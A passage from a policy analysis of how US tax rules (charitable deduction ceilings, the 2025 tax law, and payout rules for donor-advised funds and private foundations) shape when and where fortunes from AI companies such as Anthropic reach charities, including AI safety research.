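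| What the owner would otherwise do with $1 of zero-basis shares | What the owner or heirs would keep | Tax price with a full 35% deduction | Tax price with no usable deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $0.63 | $0.28 | $0.63 |
| Sell in several years | $0.74 | $0.39 | $0.74 |
| Hold until death and pay estate tax | $0.60 | $0.39 | $0.60 |
| Hold until death and avoid estate tax | $1.00 | $0.65 | $1.00 |

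In the third row, the deduction still saves 35 cents, but only 21 cents would reach the heirs after estate tax. The last row covers families who keep their wealth out of the taxable estate, for example through trusts. They have the weakest tax incentive to give. Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA affect incentives for charitable giving* notes that the higher exemption Congress set in 2017 removed the estate tax incentive for some very wealthy households. A founder worth billions still faces the tax, but an early employee with $10 million probably doesn't.

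Congress could therefore make giving cheaper relative to keeping without changing the deduction. If it taxed gains at death at the same rates as gains from a sale, heirs in the third row would keep about $0.38 instead of $0.60, and the tax price of a gift with no usable deduction would also fall by about $0.22.

### Why the deduction is worth little on a multibillion-dollar gift

Congress limits how much a donor can deduct in one year. The limit for gifts of appreciated shares is 30% of income if they go to a public charity and 20% if they go to a private foundation. The limit for cash given to a public charity is 60%. Sponsors of donor-advised funds count as public charities. Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* explains that donors can carry any excess forward for five years, after which they lose it.

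An Anthropic founder with the average pledge, about $16 billion at the offering price, and an income of $100 million a year could deduct only about 1% of the pledge. The ceiling would limit the deduction to $30 million a year, or $180 million over the year of the gift and the next five years. This would save the founder $63 million in tax, or 0.4 cents for each dollar given. A founder who gave only the deductible amount each year would need more than 500 years to fulfill the pledge.

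Selling shares raises the founder's income and therefore the deduction ceiling, but not by enough to deduct the whole $16 billion. If they sold all of the 20% they plan to keep, worth about $4 billion, they could deduct another $1.2 billion. To deduct the full amount over six years, they would need an income of about $8.9 billion a year.

For nearly all of the pledge, then, the tax price is already $0.60 or more, and it would stay there whether Congress raised, cut or abolished the deduction. The remaining tax incentive is avoiding capital gains tax. Very rich people often give well past the ceilings. Bakija and Heim cite a study by David Joulfaian, which found that wealthy taxpayers in the last few years of their lives gave almost two and a half times as much as they deducted.

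The deduction matters more to employees. Someone who joined Anthropic early might give away $9 million of shares and sell another $9 million in the same year. The sale would count as income, so the employee could deduct at least $2.7 million immediately and carry the rest forward. Each deductible dollar would have a tax price of $0.28. The OpenAI foundation gets nothing from a deduction because it is itself a charity, so this policy cannot affect the largest single block of AI money.

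### How the rules favor some routes over others

Before a company lists its stock, the deduction for donating shares depends heavily on who receives them. A donor can deduct the shares' market value, as estimated by an appraiser, if they go to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, but generally only their basis if they go to a private foundation. The lower deduction limits abuse, because the donor often controls the foundation and could gain from an inflated value for shares that nobody trades.

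If an Anthropic co-founder had given a million shares to a donor-advised fund in October 2026, the deduction would have been up to $59 million, worth about $20.7 million to a founder with enough income to use it. Giving the same shares to the founder's own foundation would have produced almost no deduction.

Listing removes most of the difference, because the shares then have a market price. The donor can deduct the full market value of listed shares given to a foundation, as long as the donor and close relatives give it no more than 10% of the company's stock in total. An average Anthropic founder owns far less than that. Shares still under a lock-up may not qualify, since the owner can't sell them at the quoted price. Once shares qualify, the remaining difference is between the 30% and 20% ceilings. A founder who moves shares into their own giving company gets no deduction until the company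 passes them to a charity.

This timing helps predict where AI money will be held. The tax rules favored donor-advised funds most strongly while these companies were private, and will do the same for the founders of the next AI company.

### How much donors respond to the price

The price elasticity of giving is the percentage change in giving when the tax price changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the price would reduce giving by about 5%. Economists usually write the elasticity as a negative number because giving falls as the price rises, but only the size matters here.

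The 2017 tax law provided an unusually clear test of how tax deductions affect giving. It raised the standard deduction for a married couple from $12,700 to $24,000 and capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. As a result, about 20% of households stopped itemizing and lost their federal tax incentive to give, even if their income and tax rate barely changed. Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024), in *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, used a long-running survey that, unlike tax returns, records gifts by people who don't itemize. Among 4,232 people, they compared those likely to stop itemizing because of the law with everyone else.

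Giving fell by about $880 for each person who stopped itemizing. Across the 23 million taxpayers who no longer claimed the deduction, that comes to about $20 billion a year, or 4% of all US giving. The lasting elasticity was about 0.6, but the response varied widely. The elasticity was an estimated 2.6 among couples whose old deductions had been close to the new standard amount, while some households with smaller deductions gave slightly more than before, perhaps because the law had cut their taxes.

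Individuals gave more in 2018, after inflation, than in 2016, as Tax Foundation points out, but incomes and share prices had also risen, so the comparison doesn't settle much. Han and colleagues compared 2018 with the trend of the previous seven years. Total giving was $439 billion, below the $460 billion that the trend predicted.

Their survey contains few very rich people, so it is weak evidence about founders. Bakija and Heim studied a group somewhat closer to them. They followed US tax returns from 1979 to 2006, in a sample that deliberately included many high earners, and compared people with similar incomes in states that changed their tax rates at different times. They estimated a lasting elasticity above 1. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported a simpler estimate of about 0.6 that did not use these differences between states. The comparison across states is more convincing,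 because it doesn't use middle earners to infer what the rich would have done.

British donors responded less. *More Giving or More Givers* (Almunia, Guceri and colleagues, 2019) uses every self-assessment tax return from 2005 to 2013, more than 75 million. In April 2010 the government raised the top income tax rate from 40% to 50% on income above £150,000, which lowered the tax price of a £1 gift from £0.60 to £0.50. The total elasticity was between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of the response came from existing donors giving more, and the rest from people who began to claim for gifts. For another group, a less visible change in a tax allowance lowered the price even further, to £0.40, but their giving hardly changed. A tax break that donors don't notice may achieve little, though a founder with tax advisers will probably notice.

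Karol, Listo and Uler (2025) argue in *The Tax-Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving and the Allocation of Tax Revenues* that people respond more to the tax price of giving when the government would otherwise spend the money on something they don't support. An AI founder who wants public money spent on safety research might therefore respond less to the tax price than one who distrusts the state.

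When tax breaks for charitable gifts shrink, some donors may give to politics instead. In 2017 France narrowed its wealth tax, and about 236,000 wealthy households lost a 75% tax credit for charitable gifts. They could still use a 66% income tax credit, so the cost to them of giving €1 rose from €0.25 to €0.34. Cagé and Guillot (2025), in *Do the Rich Substitute Political Giving for Charitable Giving*, found that these households became 0.5 percentage points more likely to give to a political party, an increase of about an eighth. French law caps gifts to parties at €7,500 a year. US law lets individuals give unlimited sums to independent political committees, so a similar shift by a few donors with AI fortunes could involve much more money.

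### Extra gifts or earlier gifts

When a tax rate is about to change, donors can save money by moving a gift from one year to another without giving more over their lifetimes. A researcher who compares only the two years will mistake the change in timing for a change in generosity. Bakija and Heim found a large spike in gifts by very high earners in 1986, just before a tax reform made deductions less valuable.

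Economists have disagreed for decades about how much of the response is a change in the timing of gifts rather than in the total given. In 1995 William Randolph estimated an elasticity of 0.5 for lasting changes in the price of giving and 1.5 for temporary ones, which suggests that donors mainly adjust their timing. In 2002 Gerald Auten, Holger Sieg and Charles Clotfelter found nearly the reverse, with an elasticity usually above 1 for lasting changes and a small one for temporary changes. Both studies used parts of the same Treasury collection of tax returns, but they used different methods to separate lasting price changes from temporary ones. That separation is difficult because nobody can observe what tax rate a donor expected to face the next year.

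Han and colleagues measured the rise in giving just before the 2017 law took effect and the drop that followed. They concluded that early gifts accounted for about 20% of the drop, or roughly $4 billion, leaving a lasting loss of about $16 billion a year. An analyst at the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor network that favors lighter regulation, rejected this conclusion, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Likely Giving $16 Billion Less Each Year After Tax Law Change*. But he and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm agreed that Congress should stop tying the tax incentive to itemizing.

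Timing will make it especially hard to tell how much a larger deduction increases giving from AI fortunes. Founders and employees will have their highest incomes, and so the highest ceilings on their deductions, in the years when they first sell shares. They would have reason to bunch their gifts into those years even if the deduction stayed the same. If Congress raised the deduction in 2027 and giving jumped in 2028, much of the jump would have happened anyway.

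### Whether the extra giving is worth the lost revenue

A simple test compares the extra money charities receive with the extra cost to the Treasury. Charities gain more than the Treasury loses if the elasticity of giving is above 1, and less if it is below 1. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 in cash at a tax price of $0.65, so the donor pays $650 and the Treasury pays $350. Congress then cuts the price by 10%, to $0.585.

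| Elasticity | New gift | Extra money for charity | Extra cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (close to the British estimate) | $1,032 | $32 | $78 |
| 0.6 (average US donor after 2017) | $1,065 | $65 | $92 |
| 1 | $1,111 | $111 | $111 |
| 2 | $1,235 | $235 | $162 |

At an elasticity of 1, the donor still pays $650, so all of the Treasury's extra money reaches the charity. Below 1, the donor uses part of the tax break to pay less, while above 1, the donor also gives more of their own money.

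Han and colleagues concluded that, for people who stopped itemizing, the deduction had cost the Treasury more than it had added to their giving. For the high earners in Bakija and Heim's study, the deduction added at least as much to giving as it cost.

Almunia and colleagues argue that a larger subsidy can be justified even if it fails the test, because the money that doesn't reach charity stays with the donor and has some value there. A government that wants charities to have more money could instead tax people and make grants, but raising £1 of tax costs the British economy an estimated £1.13 to £1.36. On those figures, an elasticity above roughly 0.13 to 0.28 is enough to justify a larger subsidy, and their own estimates mostly exceed that threshold. They assume that a private gift is as good as a government grant, and they count a donor's tax saving as a benefit to society. Few legislators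 would count it that way for a founder who keeps $4 billion after giving away the rest, so the stricter revenue test is the better guide for the AI fortunes.

Even that test is too generous when a founder has already pledged the money, because the $63 million tax saving in the earlier example may not increase what charity receives.

### The 2025 tax law

Congress changed the deduction again in the law often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Four changes took effect in 2026.

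People in the top 37% tax bracket can now save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted. McClelland and Patel, in *One Big, Beautiful Bill Complicates Charitable Giving*, calculate that a $1,000 gift now saves such a donor $350, compared with $370 before. If Congress had let the 2017 tax rates expire, the gift would have saved $396.

People who itemize can no longer deduct the first part of their giving, up to 0.5% of income. Kraschel and York's *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* gives the example of a taxpayer with an income of $200,000 who gives $10,000 and can deduct $9,000. Companies can deduct only the part of their giving above 1% of taxable income, up to the existing ceiling of 10%.

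People who take the standard deduction can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple. Gifts to donor-advised funds don't count, according to *Charitable giving shifts to targeted gifts as new tax rules bite* (Greenberg, 2026).

In *The Philanthropy Outlook*, Bergdoll, Rooney and Ackerman (2026) compared giving under the new rules with what it would have been under the old ones. *The Philanthropy Outlook 2026* (CCS Fundraising, 2026) gives their central estimates. CCS Fundraising, which advises charities on raising money, paid for the research.

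| Change | Effect on giving per year |
|---|---|
| Deduction for people who don't itemize | +$4.39 billion |
| 0.5% floor for people who itemize | −$2.43 billion |
| 35% cap for the top bracket | −$6.10 billion |
| 1% floor for companies | −$1.55 billion |
| Total | −$5.69 billion |

The total is about 1% of US giving. NonProfit PRO's *Tax Changes Could Bring More Donors but Less Charitable Giving* reports a range of $2.5 billion to $11.7 billion, depending on how donors respond. These figures are not a forecast that giving will fall. Bergdoll told Newsday that the wider economy would probably affect giving in 2026 much more than the law would.

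The 35% cap accounts for most of the loss, and that part rests on a strong assumption about how much donors respond to price. Bergdoll and Rooney report in *Tax changes taking effect in 2026 may boost the number of donors* that households likely to face the cap give more than $100 billion a year, so the estimate implies that they will give about 6% less. Yet the cap raises the price of giving a dollar in cash by only about 3%, from $0.63 to $0.65. If all these gifts were cash, the elasticity would have to be nearly 2. It could be lower if many were shares, because giving shares has a lower after-tax price and the same two-cent increase is a larger percentage of it. If the elasticity for these households' cash gifts were 0.6, the cap would cost charities about $2 billion, and the total loss would shrink to about $1.5 billion.

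While Congress was still debating the bill, studies commissioned by Independent Sector, an association of nonprofits and foundations, found that the cap would reduce giving by far more than it would raise in revenue, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Billions in Charitable Giving Could Be Lost* (2025). That result also depends on donors in the top bracket responding strongly to the cap.

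The new deduction for people who don't itemize looks weaker on the revenue test. Kraschel and York estimate that it will cost about $74 billion through 2034, or roughly $8 billion a year, which is nearly twice the extra giving. This is because, as Bergdoll and Rooney found, about 85% of giving by people who don't itemize comes from those who already give more than the new limit. They get a tax cut but no reason to give more. The extra giving comes partly from new donors. Uchida (2026), in *How new charitable deduction rules will cut giving by $5.69 billion*, reports that as many as 8.7 million more households could start giving, but they would add only $1.34 billion.

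The 0.5% floor does better because it withdraws the subsidy mostly from gifts people would make anyway. It raises about $63 billion over the same period, or around $7 billion a year, and reduces giving by $2.43 billion. But donors can get around it by bunching several years of gifts into one. Greenberg reports that advisers now suggest putting two or three years of giving into a donor-advised fund at once and granting it to charities over time. Jim Kaufman, an adviser in Atlanta, told him that tax law influences "how and when people give more than whether they give."

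Some donors probably also gave early, before the new limits began. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Gifts and the New Tax Law* (2025) reported that economists expected high earners to move gifts into 2025 and give less from 2026. Part of the 5.7% rise in US giving in 2025 may therefore be money that charities would otherwise have received later.

Most companies no longer have a tax reason to give. Uchida cites a survey in which only 28% of companies gave at least 1% of their profits, although those companies supplied 89% of the money donated. The 1% floor need not discourage an AI company from paying for safety research, however. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company can deduct a payment as an ordinary business expense if it expects to benefit financially, and the floor doesn't apply to such expenses.

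### A museum and a safety laboratory

If the Californian founder gives $1 million of shares and can use the full deduction, the gift costs about $280,000 whether it goes to an art museum or to a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. If officials raise the deduction to increase safety research, most of the new money will go where donors already prefer to give. In the 2025 count of gifts of $10 million or more, higher education received 71% of the money. If an extra $1 billion from such donors followed the same pattern, colleges would get $710 million, and everything outside education, health and the arts would share about $110 million.

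Neutral rules can still affect causes unevenly. Han and colleagues found that the 2017 law had little effect on gifts to religious congregations. Over half of the drop in giving was in gifts to groups such as food and youth charities, international aid organizations and the United Way. These charities are the most likely to help someone who has lost a job, and their supporters include many of the middle-income households that stopped itemizing. A legislator concerned about displaced workers might get more from a deduction for these households than from a higher rate for billionaires, provided it rewarded gifts above what they already give. To favor safety research over museums, Congress would have to treat gifts to the two differently, for example by setting a higher rate for safety research.

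## Making donor-advised funds pay out

Money in a donor-advised fund may take years to reach a working charity, even though the donor has already taken the tax deduction. Much of the AI employees' stock, along with the company match, will go into these accounts, so Congress could change their rules to affect when charities receive the money.

### Why the accounts suit AI employees

Someone who joined an AI company early may hold a fortune in a single stock that nobody can yet trade, and may never have made a large gift. The big sponsors of donor-advised funds accept shares in private companies, which a food bank would struggle to value or sell. About two thirds of contributions to these funds are non-cash assets, including private stock, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor-Advised Funds*. The donor can take the deduction in a year of unusually high income and choose the charities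 later.

Investments also grow tax-free inside the account. Fidelity Charitable, the largest sponsor, says this growth has added $22.2 billion to the money available for grants since it opened. The growth gives donors a legitimate reason to wait, but taxpayers pay their share of the gift at the start. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that share at up to 73 cents of every dollar the richest Americans donate.

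### The national totals

As of December 2026, the newest national figures come from *The Annual DAF Report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 1,485 sponsors' tax returns for fiscal 2024. Heist, Vance-McMullen and their colleagues belong to the Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative, a group of academics who took over the survey from the National Philanthropic Trust, itself a sponsor.

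Donors put $89.6 billion into the accounts that year, 37% more than the year before. Sponsors granted $64.9 billion, up 19%, and held about $326 billion at the end of the year, up 27.5%. The total of 3.56 million accounts is misleading. Chariot's *7 Top Takeaways from the New 2025 DAF Report for Nonprofit Fundraisers* reports that about 2.85 million of them belong to donation processors, which handle workplace giving and hold an average of $968 per account. The other 710,634 accounts average $455,495.

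### How to measure payout

The payout rate is the money granted in a year divided by the assets held. Every version of the calculation uses the same grants, but people disagree about which assets to count.

If assets grew by 27.5% to about $326 billion, the accounts began the year with about $256 billion. Adding $89.6 billion of contributions and subtracting $64.9 billion of grants gives about $281 billion, so investment returns must have added the remaining $46 billion or so. Over the year, sponsors therefore had about $391 billion available to grant.

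| Method | Grants divided by | Payout rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Current industry method | Assets at the start of the year ($256 billion) | 25.3% |
| Older industry method | Assets at the end of the year ($326 billion) | 19.9% |
| Research Collaborative's main method for single accounts | Starting assets plus contributions ($346 billion) | 18.8% |
| Andreoni and Madoff's method | End-of-year assets plus grants ($391 billion) | 16.6% |

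The industry method counts grants made from money that arrived during the year, but leaves that money out of the assets it divides by. In *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly* (2020), economist James Andreoni and law professor Ray Madoff show how far this can distort the result. Suppose a sponsor has one customer with $10,000, who grants nothing and earns $1,000. A second customer opens an account with $100,000 and grants all of it immediately. The industry method divides the $100,000 in grants by the $10,000 in starting assets, which gives a payout rate of 1,000%. Andreoni and Madoff divide by the $111,000 that was available and get 90%.

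Their method errs in the other direction when donors give late in the year. About 36% of the money arrives in December, and the method treats a gift made on December 30 as if the donor had all year to grant it. The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *Technical Appendix to the 2024 National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) warns that all these formulas rest on doubtful assumptions about how much money is available. Monthly balances would solve most of the problem, but sponsors' tax returns don't include them.

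Sponsors defend the industry method because researchers use it for private foundations, which paid out 8.1% in 2024 by the same measure. Andreoni and Madoff reply that donors to these accounts get the same tax treatment as people who give directly to charity, and a direct gift pays out 100% at once. Their method better measures the share of available money that sponsors granted. The industry method will become less reliable if donors contribute large amounts of AI stock, because grants from the new money will raise the payout rate immediately, while the contributed assets won't count until the following year.

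All the methods also count transfers between sponsors as grants. If a donor moves an account from Fidelity Charitable to Vanguard Charitable, the figures include the move as a grant, although no working charity has received anything. When the donor later recommends a real grant, the same money counts again. Andreoni and Madoff looked at Fidelity's transfers to just 24 other sponsors in 2017 and found that these transfers had inflated its reported grants by 3% to 4%. The true figure is probably higher, because they didn't check more than a thousand other sponsors.

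### What individual accounts do

Even a correct average payout rate is a poor guide to how many accounts sit idle. If one donor grants everything and another with the same balance grants nothing, their combined payout rate is 50%. *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024), by the Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative, collected anonymous records for 57,539 accounts from 111 sponsors, covering 2014 to 2022.

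In an average year, 37% of the accounts made no grant. From 2020 to 2022, 22% made none, and over four years about 20% made none. The median account paid out about 9% a year, while the mean was 18% because a minority of accounts paid out very quickly. The choice of payout formula made little difference to the median, which was between 8.2% and 8.7% under all four formulas tested.

Many of the idle accounts were new. Of all accounts opened before 2020, 17% granted nothing in the three years, compared with 35% of those opened later. Among accounts followed from the day they opened, two thirds made no grant in the first year, but after three years 54% had granted at least half of their starting sum. After eight years, 58% had granted their full starting sum, and 8% had still granted nothing.

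Large accounts are more relevant to AI fortunes. Those with $10 million or more made up 1% of the accounts but held 60% of the assets. Few of them were completely idle, but half paid out less than 5% a year, the minimum the law sets for private foundations.

| Account size | Median payout rate | Share granting nothing in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 10.1% | 23.8% |
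| $100,000 to $1 million | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| $10 million or more | 5.0% | 8.7% |

The study may overstate or understate how much the accounts pay out. More than 300 sponsors were invited, and participation was voluntary. Those that took part withheld about 63 accounts, mostly above $100 million, because outsiders might have recognized the donors. These accounts are the most similar to what an AI founder would open. On the other hand, the main sample leaves out accounts that had closed, often after granting everything. Among sponsors that included closed accounts, the mean payout rate was about 22%.

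### Whether the accounts add to giving

Sponsors say the accounts make people more generous. In a survey by DAFgiving360, the second-largest sponsor, 73% of donors said they gave more because of their account, according to Pulse 2.0's *DAFgiving360 Donors Grant Nearly $10 Billion to Charities*. In the Research Collaborative's survey, 94% said they had "sustained or increased" their giving, but that figure includes people who gave the same as before. Both surveys asked donors to judge their own generosity, and neither had a comparison group.

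Andreoni and Madoff reached the opposite conclusion, estimating the harm to charities at $300 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scholars Debate Whether a $300 Billion Estimate on Harm to Charities*. Philanthropy Roundtable objected in *Flawed Study Makes Erroneous Claims About DAFs* (2022) that the result depends on an assumption, which Andreoni had acknowledged, about what people would have given without donor-advised funds. The estimate is more than twice the $122 billion that all the accounts held in 2018, so money waiting in them could explain only part of it. Neither side has good evidence on whether the accounts increase total giving.

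The evidence on delay is better, and delay has some advantages, since money held in the accounts is available later when charities need it. *Understanding Donor-Advised Funds* (Heist and Vance-McMullen, 2019) found that grants from the accounts held up fairly well in recessions and that payout rates rose. A payout rate can rise simply because share prices have fallen, so the steady grants matter more. DePaul University's *New data reveals the giving patterns underlying the growth of donor-advised funds* reports that, in an earlier study by the same group, accounts above $1 million supplied 86% of the increase in grants in the first year of the pandemic.

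Charities now get a much larger share of their income from donor-advised funds. *5 takeaways from the 2026 DAF Fundraising Report* (Uchida, 2026) covers 54 national nonprofits whose income from the funds rose by a median of 75% between 2022 and 2025, while their other income rose by 12%. Some of that increase must come from donors who used to write checks and now recommend grants.

The accounts also fund a somewhat different mix of causes than charitable giving as a whole. Arts groups received about 9% of grant money from 2014 to 2018, compared with 4% of all giving, and education received the largest share, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Education Charities Continue to Receive Largest Share of Donor-Advised Fund Grants*. Social service charities received 20% of grants from the accounts and 25% of all giving, according to figures quoted on TaxProf Blog. Wealthier people tend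 to open these accounts, and they favored universities and museums before the accounts became popular, so the difference doesn't prove that the accounts changed where anyone gave.

### The 2021 bill

The most detailed reform so far is the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in June 2021. It would have let donors either take the deduction immediately, if the sponsor granted the money within 15 years, or keep the money in the account for up to 50 years and take the deduction only as the grants went out. Sponsors that missed a deadline would have owed a 50% tax on the money left. Community foundations, which serve a particular area, would have had gentler rules, including no deadline on a donor's first $1 million.

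For unlisted shares, the bill would have delayed the deduction until the sponsor sold them and limited it to the sale price. This provision would have affected AI employees more than any other in the bill. If an employee gave shares appraised at $59 each and the sponsor later sold them for $30 each, the employee could have deducted at most $30 a share.

Founders could have chosen the 50-year account at little cost, because the deduction is worth almost nothing on a pledge as large as theirs. Donors in those accounts would still have avoided capital gains tax. Even employees could have waited until the fifteenth year to distribute the money, which is far too late for research on the next few generations of AI systems.

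Fund sponsors objected that deadlines would take away the flexibility that attracts donors. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, and Congress hasn't enacted any of the bill's rules for the accounts since. An earlier proposal by Representative Dave Camp, with a five-year deadline, also failed.

### A minimum for each account

Another approach is to require a minimum payout each year, as the law does for foundations. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Charitable Giving and Donor Advised Funds* (2012) concluded that a minimum for each sponsor would not work. Fewer than 4% of sponsors with 100 or more accounts paid out less than 5% of their total assets, so the rule would have affected few of them. Among sponsors with only one account, where the payout rate reflects a single donor's giving, more than 70% paid out less than 5%, even though the average was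 over 10%.

In 2020 a group of donors and foundation leaders asked Congress to require every donor-advised fund account to pay out 10% a year for three years. No federal law requires a minimum payout today.

A donor could avoid a badly written payout minimum by moving money between sponsors. Suppose the rule applies to the account's balance on January 1 and counts any payment to another public charity, including another sponsor. Each December the donor could move the whole account to a different sponsor, which would count as a 100% payout even though no working charity received anything. Congress could prevent this by excluding transfers between sponsors and making the new sponsor responsible for any payout the old one still owed.

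A token grant would not meet a percentage minimum, but it can satisfy sponsors' voluntary rules. Most sponsors have an inactivity policy, under which they contact the donor of an inactive account and eventually start making grants from it themselves, often after three years. Philanthropy Roundtable found such policies at every national sponsor whose rules it could establish. But if a policy requires only that an account make a grant, $500 from a $10 million account is enough. And 17% of accounts open since before 2020 still granted nothing in three years.

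Sponsors have a stronger objection about endowed accounts, which limit grants to a small percentage each year so that the money lasts. These make up about 9% of accounts and had a median payout rate of 2.9%. A 10% minimum would gradually use them up, contrary to the terms on which people gave. Congress could exempt existing endowed accounts, but if it also exempted new ones, any reluctant donor could avoid the minimum by opening an endowed account.

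### Disclosure by account

A lighter reform would have sponsors report each account's balance, contributions and grants, under a number instead of the donor's name. Andreoni and Madoff also want sponsors to report transfers to one another separately, which would be easy because sponsors know when they are paying each other. California legislators considered a disclosure bill in 2020 but did not pass it, and federal law still requires only totals for each sponsor.

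Sponsors say that donors value their privacy, but less than 4% of grants in the national study were anonymous to the charity, so most donors don't mind the recipient knowing. Even if a report listed accounts by number instead of name, the biggest donors would be easy to identify, because anyone could guess who had opened a $2 billion account the month after a lock-up ended. Donors could make this harder by splitting their money among several sponsors, or avoid the report altogether by using a giving company.

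*The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, instead proposes ranking sponsors publicly by the share of assets they deploy. The ranking would need careful design. Donation processors would rank near the top because they pass on workplace gifts. They granted $3.8 billion in 2024 and ended the year with about $2.8 billion, a payout rate of about 58% by Andreoni and Madoff's method. A sponsor full of slow but generous donors could also improve its position by encouraging transfers.

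### The Treasury rules proposed in 2023

In November 2023 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service proposed rules on which funds count as donor-advised and which payments from them are improper. The Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* explains that a sponsor would owe a 20% tax on a payment that served no charitable purpose or gave the donor more than an incidental benefit. A manager who knowingly approved the payment would owe 5%. The proposed rules set no deadline or minimum for payouts, so a donor could comply while leaving all the money in the fund.

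They would decide which accounts a later payout law covered. A fund that pays only one named public charity would fall outside the definition. So would a fund where an independent committee chooses the grants, provided the donor doesn't pick most of its members and recommends only experts, not relatives. An AI founder could avoid any minimum payout by giving $1 billion to a fund for a single safety institute, but would lose the freedom to change charities.

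The Council on Foundations, whose members include many sponsors, objects most to how the proposed rules treat investment advisers. An adviser who manages both a donor's own money and the donor's fund could count as an adviser to the fund, and the sponsor could then no longer pay that adviser from it. EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) reports that the Treasury kept the rules on its work plan while dropping other projects on donor-advised funds. The Treasury had not finalized the rules by May 2026, when the Council on Foundations (2026) asked it to finish them and to propose companion rules on benefits to donors.

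### A minimum on $10 billion of AI shares

Suppose AI employees have put $10 billion of shares into donor-advised funds, less than a sixth of what Anthropic's staff pledges and match would be worth at the offering price. The sponsors have sold the shares and earn 5% a year on the proceeds. Each account pays out exactly the minimum, calculated from its balance at the start of the year.

| Minimum | Grants in the first year | Grants over ten years | Left after ten years |
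|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 10% | $1.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

The 5% minimum would never reduce the balance, because the investments would earn back each year's grants. The 10% minimum would shrink it by about 5% a year.

Most of that money would have gone out anyway. If the AI accounts behaved like the accounts of $10 million or more in the national study, they would pay out an average of about 11%, or $1.1 billion a year, without any rule. If the money is spread evenly across accounts and only donors below the minimum change what they do, a 5% minimum would add about $150 million a year and a 10% minimum about $450 million. But if donors who would have given more also came to treat 10% as the normal amount, total grants would fall to $1 billion, slightly less than with no rule.

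If the sponsors of Anthropic employees' accounts owed a 10% payout for 2027, they would have about seven months after the lock-up to sell about 12 million shares, valued at the offering price. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of millions that other holders can sell. A payout requirement is much harder to meet when a company stays private and sponsors can't sell its shares. They could pass some of the shares on to a charity if the company allows it, but the charity couldn't sell them either. Using other donors' cash would be unfair to those donors, and borrowing would put the sponsor at risk if the company failed.

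A fall in the share price would make this worse. If the accounts held $10 billion of shares on January 1 and the price halved before the sponsors could sell, the $1 billion they had to pay out would be 20% of the shares' remaining value.

Congress could suspend the minimum payout until the sponsor is free to sell, but donors could then avoid it forever by giving assets that nobody ever buys, such as a stake in a family company. A time limit on the suspension would help, perhaps with the missed payments due over several years after the first sale. If two suspended years at 10% came due all at once, donors would have to quickly find recipients for $2 billion of the original $10 billion. Universities could take the money immediately but most AI safety groups could not, so a rule meant to speed AI money to neglected causes could send more of it to prestigious ones.

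## Making foundations pay out

Private foundations must already pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, and reformers want a similar rule for donor-advised funds. The minimum will apply to any private foundation an AI founder opens. The OpenAI foundation is exempt because it qualifies as a public charity.

### How the 5% rule works

In the 1960s a family could take a tax deduction for giving company shares to its own foundation, but working charities might get very little because the shares might pay almost no dividends. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 made foundations pay out their net income or a set percentage of their assets, whichever was higher. Congress fixed the percentage at 5% in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015). Interest rates and inflation were high in 1981. Under the old test,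 a foundation with $100 million of bonds paying 12% had to give away all $12 million, even if it needed most of that to keep up with prices. After the change, it had to give away $5 million.

Suppose a founder's foundation holds listed investments that average $1 billion over 2028. When calculating its required payout, it can exclude 1.5% of that as cash for running costs, along with any property it uses directly for charity, such as its offices. The payout is 5% of the remaining $985 million, or $49.25 million, minus the federal tax on its investment income, a flat 1.39% according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. If the foundation earned $60 million in dividends and gains, the tax is about $0.8 million, and it must pay out about $48.4 million by the end of 2029.

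The tax is much larger in the year the foundation sells the founder's shares, because the foundation takes over the founder's basis of nearly zero. On a $1 billion sale, the foundation would owe $13.9 million, and its required payout would fall to about $35 million. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund would owe nothing on the same sale.

Grants to public charities count toward the minimum payout, and so do the reasonable costs of making them, such as grantmakers' salaries. Counting salaries suits AI safety, which is short of grantmakers. The cost of managing investments doesn't count. A foundation can also count a program-related investment, such as a cheap loan to a safety laboratory, but when the laboratory repays it, the foundation must add the money to that year's required payout.

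A grant to a donor-advised fund counts in full toward the minimum payout, even if the foundation's founder advises the account, because the sponsor is a public charity that the founder doesn't legally control. A foundation could therefore meet the minimum every year without any working charity receiving money. Congress enacted neither the 2021 bill on donor-advised funds, which would have restricted this, nor the Biden administration's later proposal to count such a grant only if the sponsor passed the money on by the end of the following year.

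Foundations have some flexibility about when they pay. A foundation that pays more than the minimum can use the excess to reduce what it owes over the next five years. If the $1 billion foundation paid out $150 million in one year, it would owe almost nothing for the next two. A foundation can also count money set aside for a specific project toward the minimum if it pays the money within 60 months, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A founder could use a set-aside to commit money to a new safety institute before it had enough staff to spend the money.

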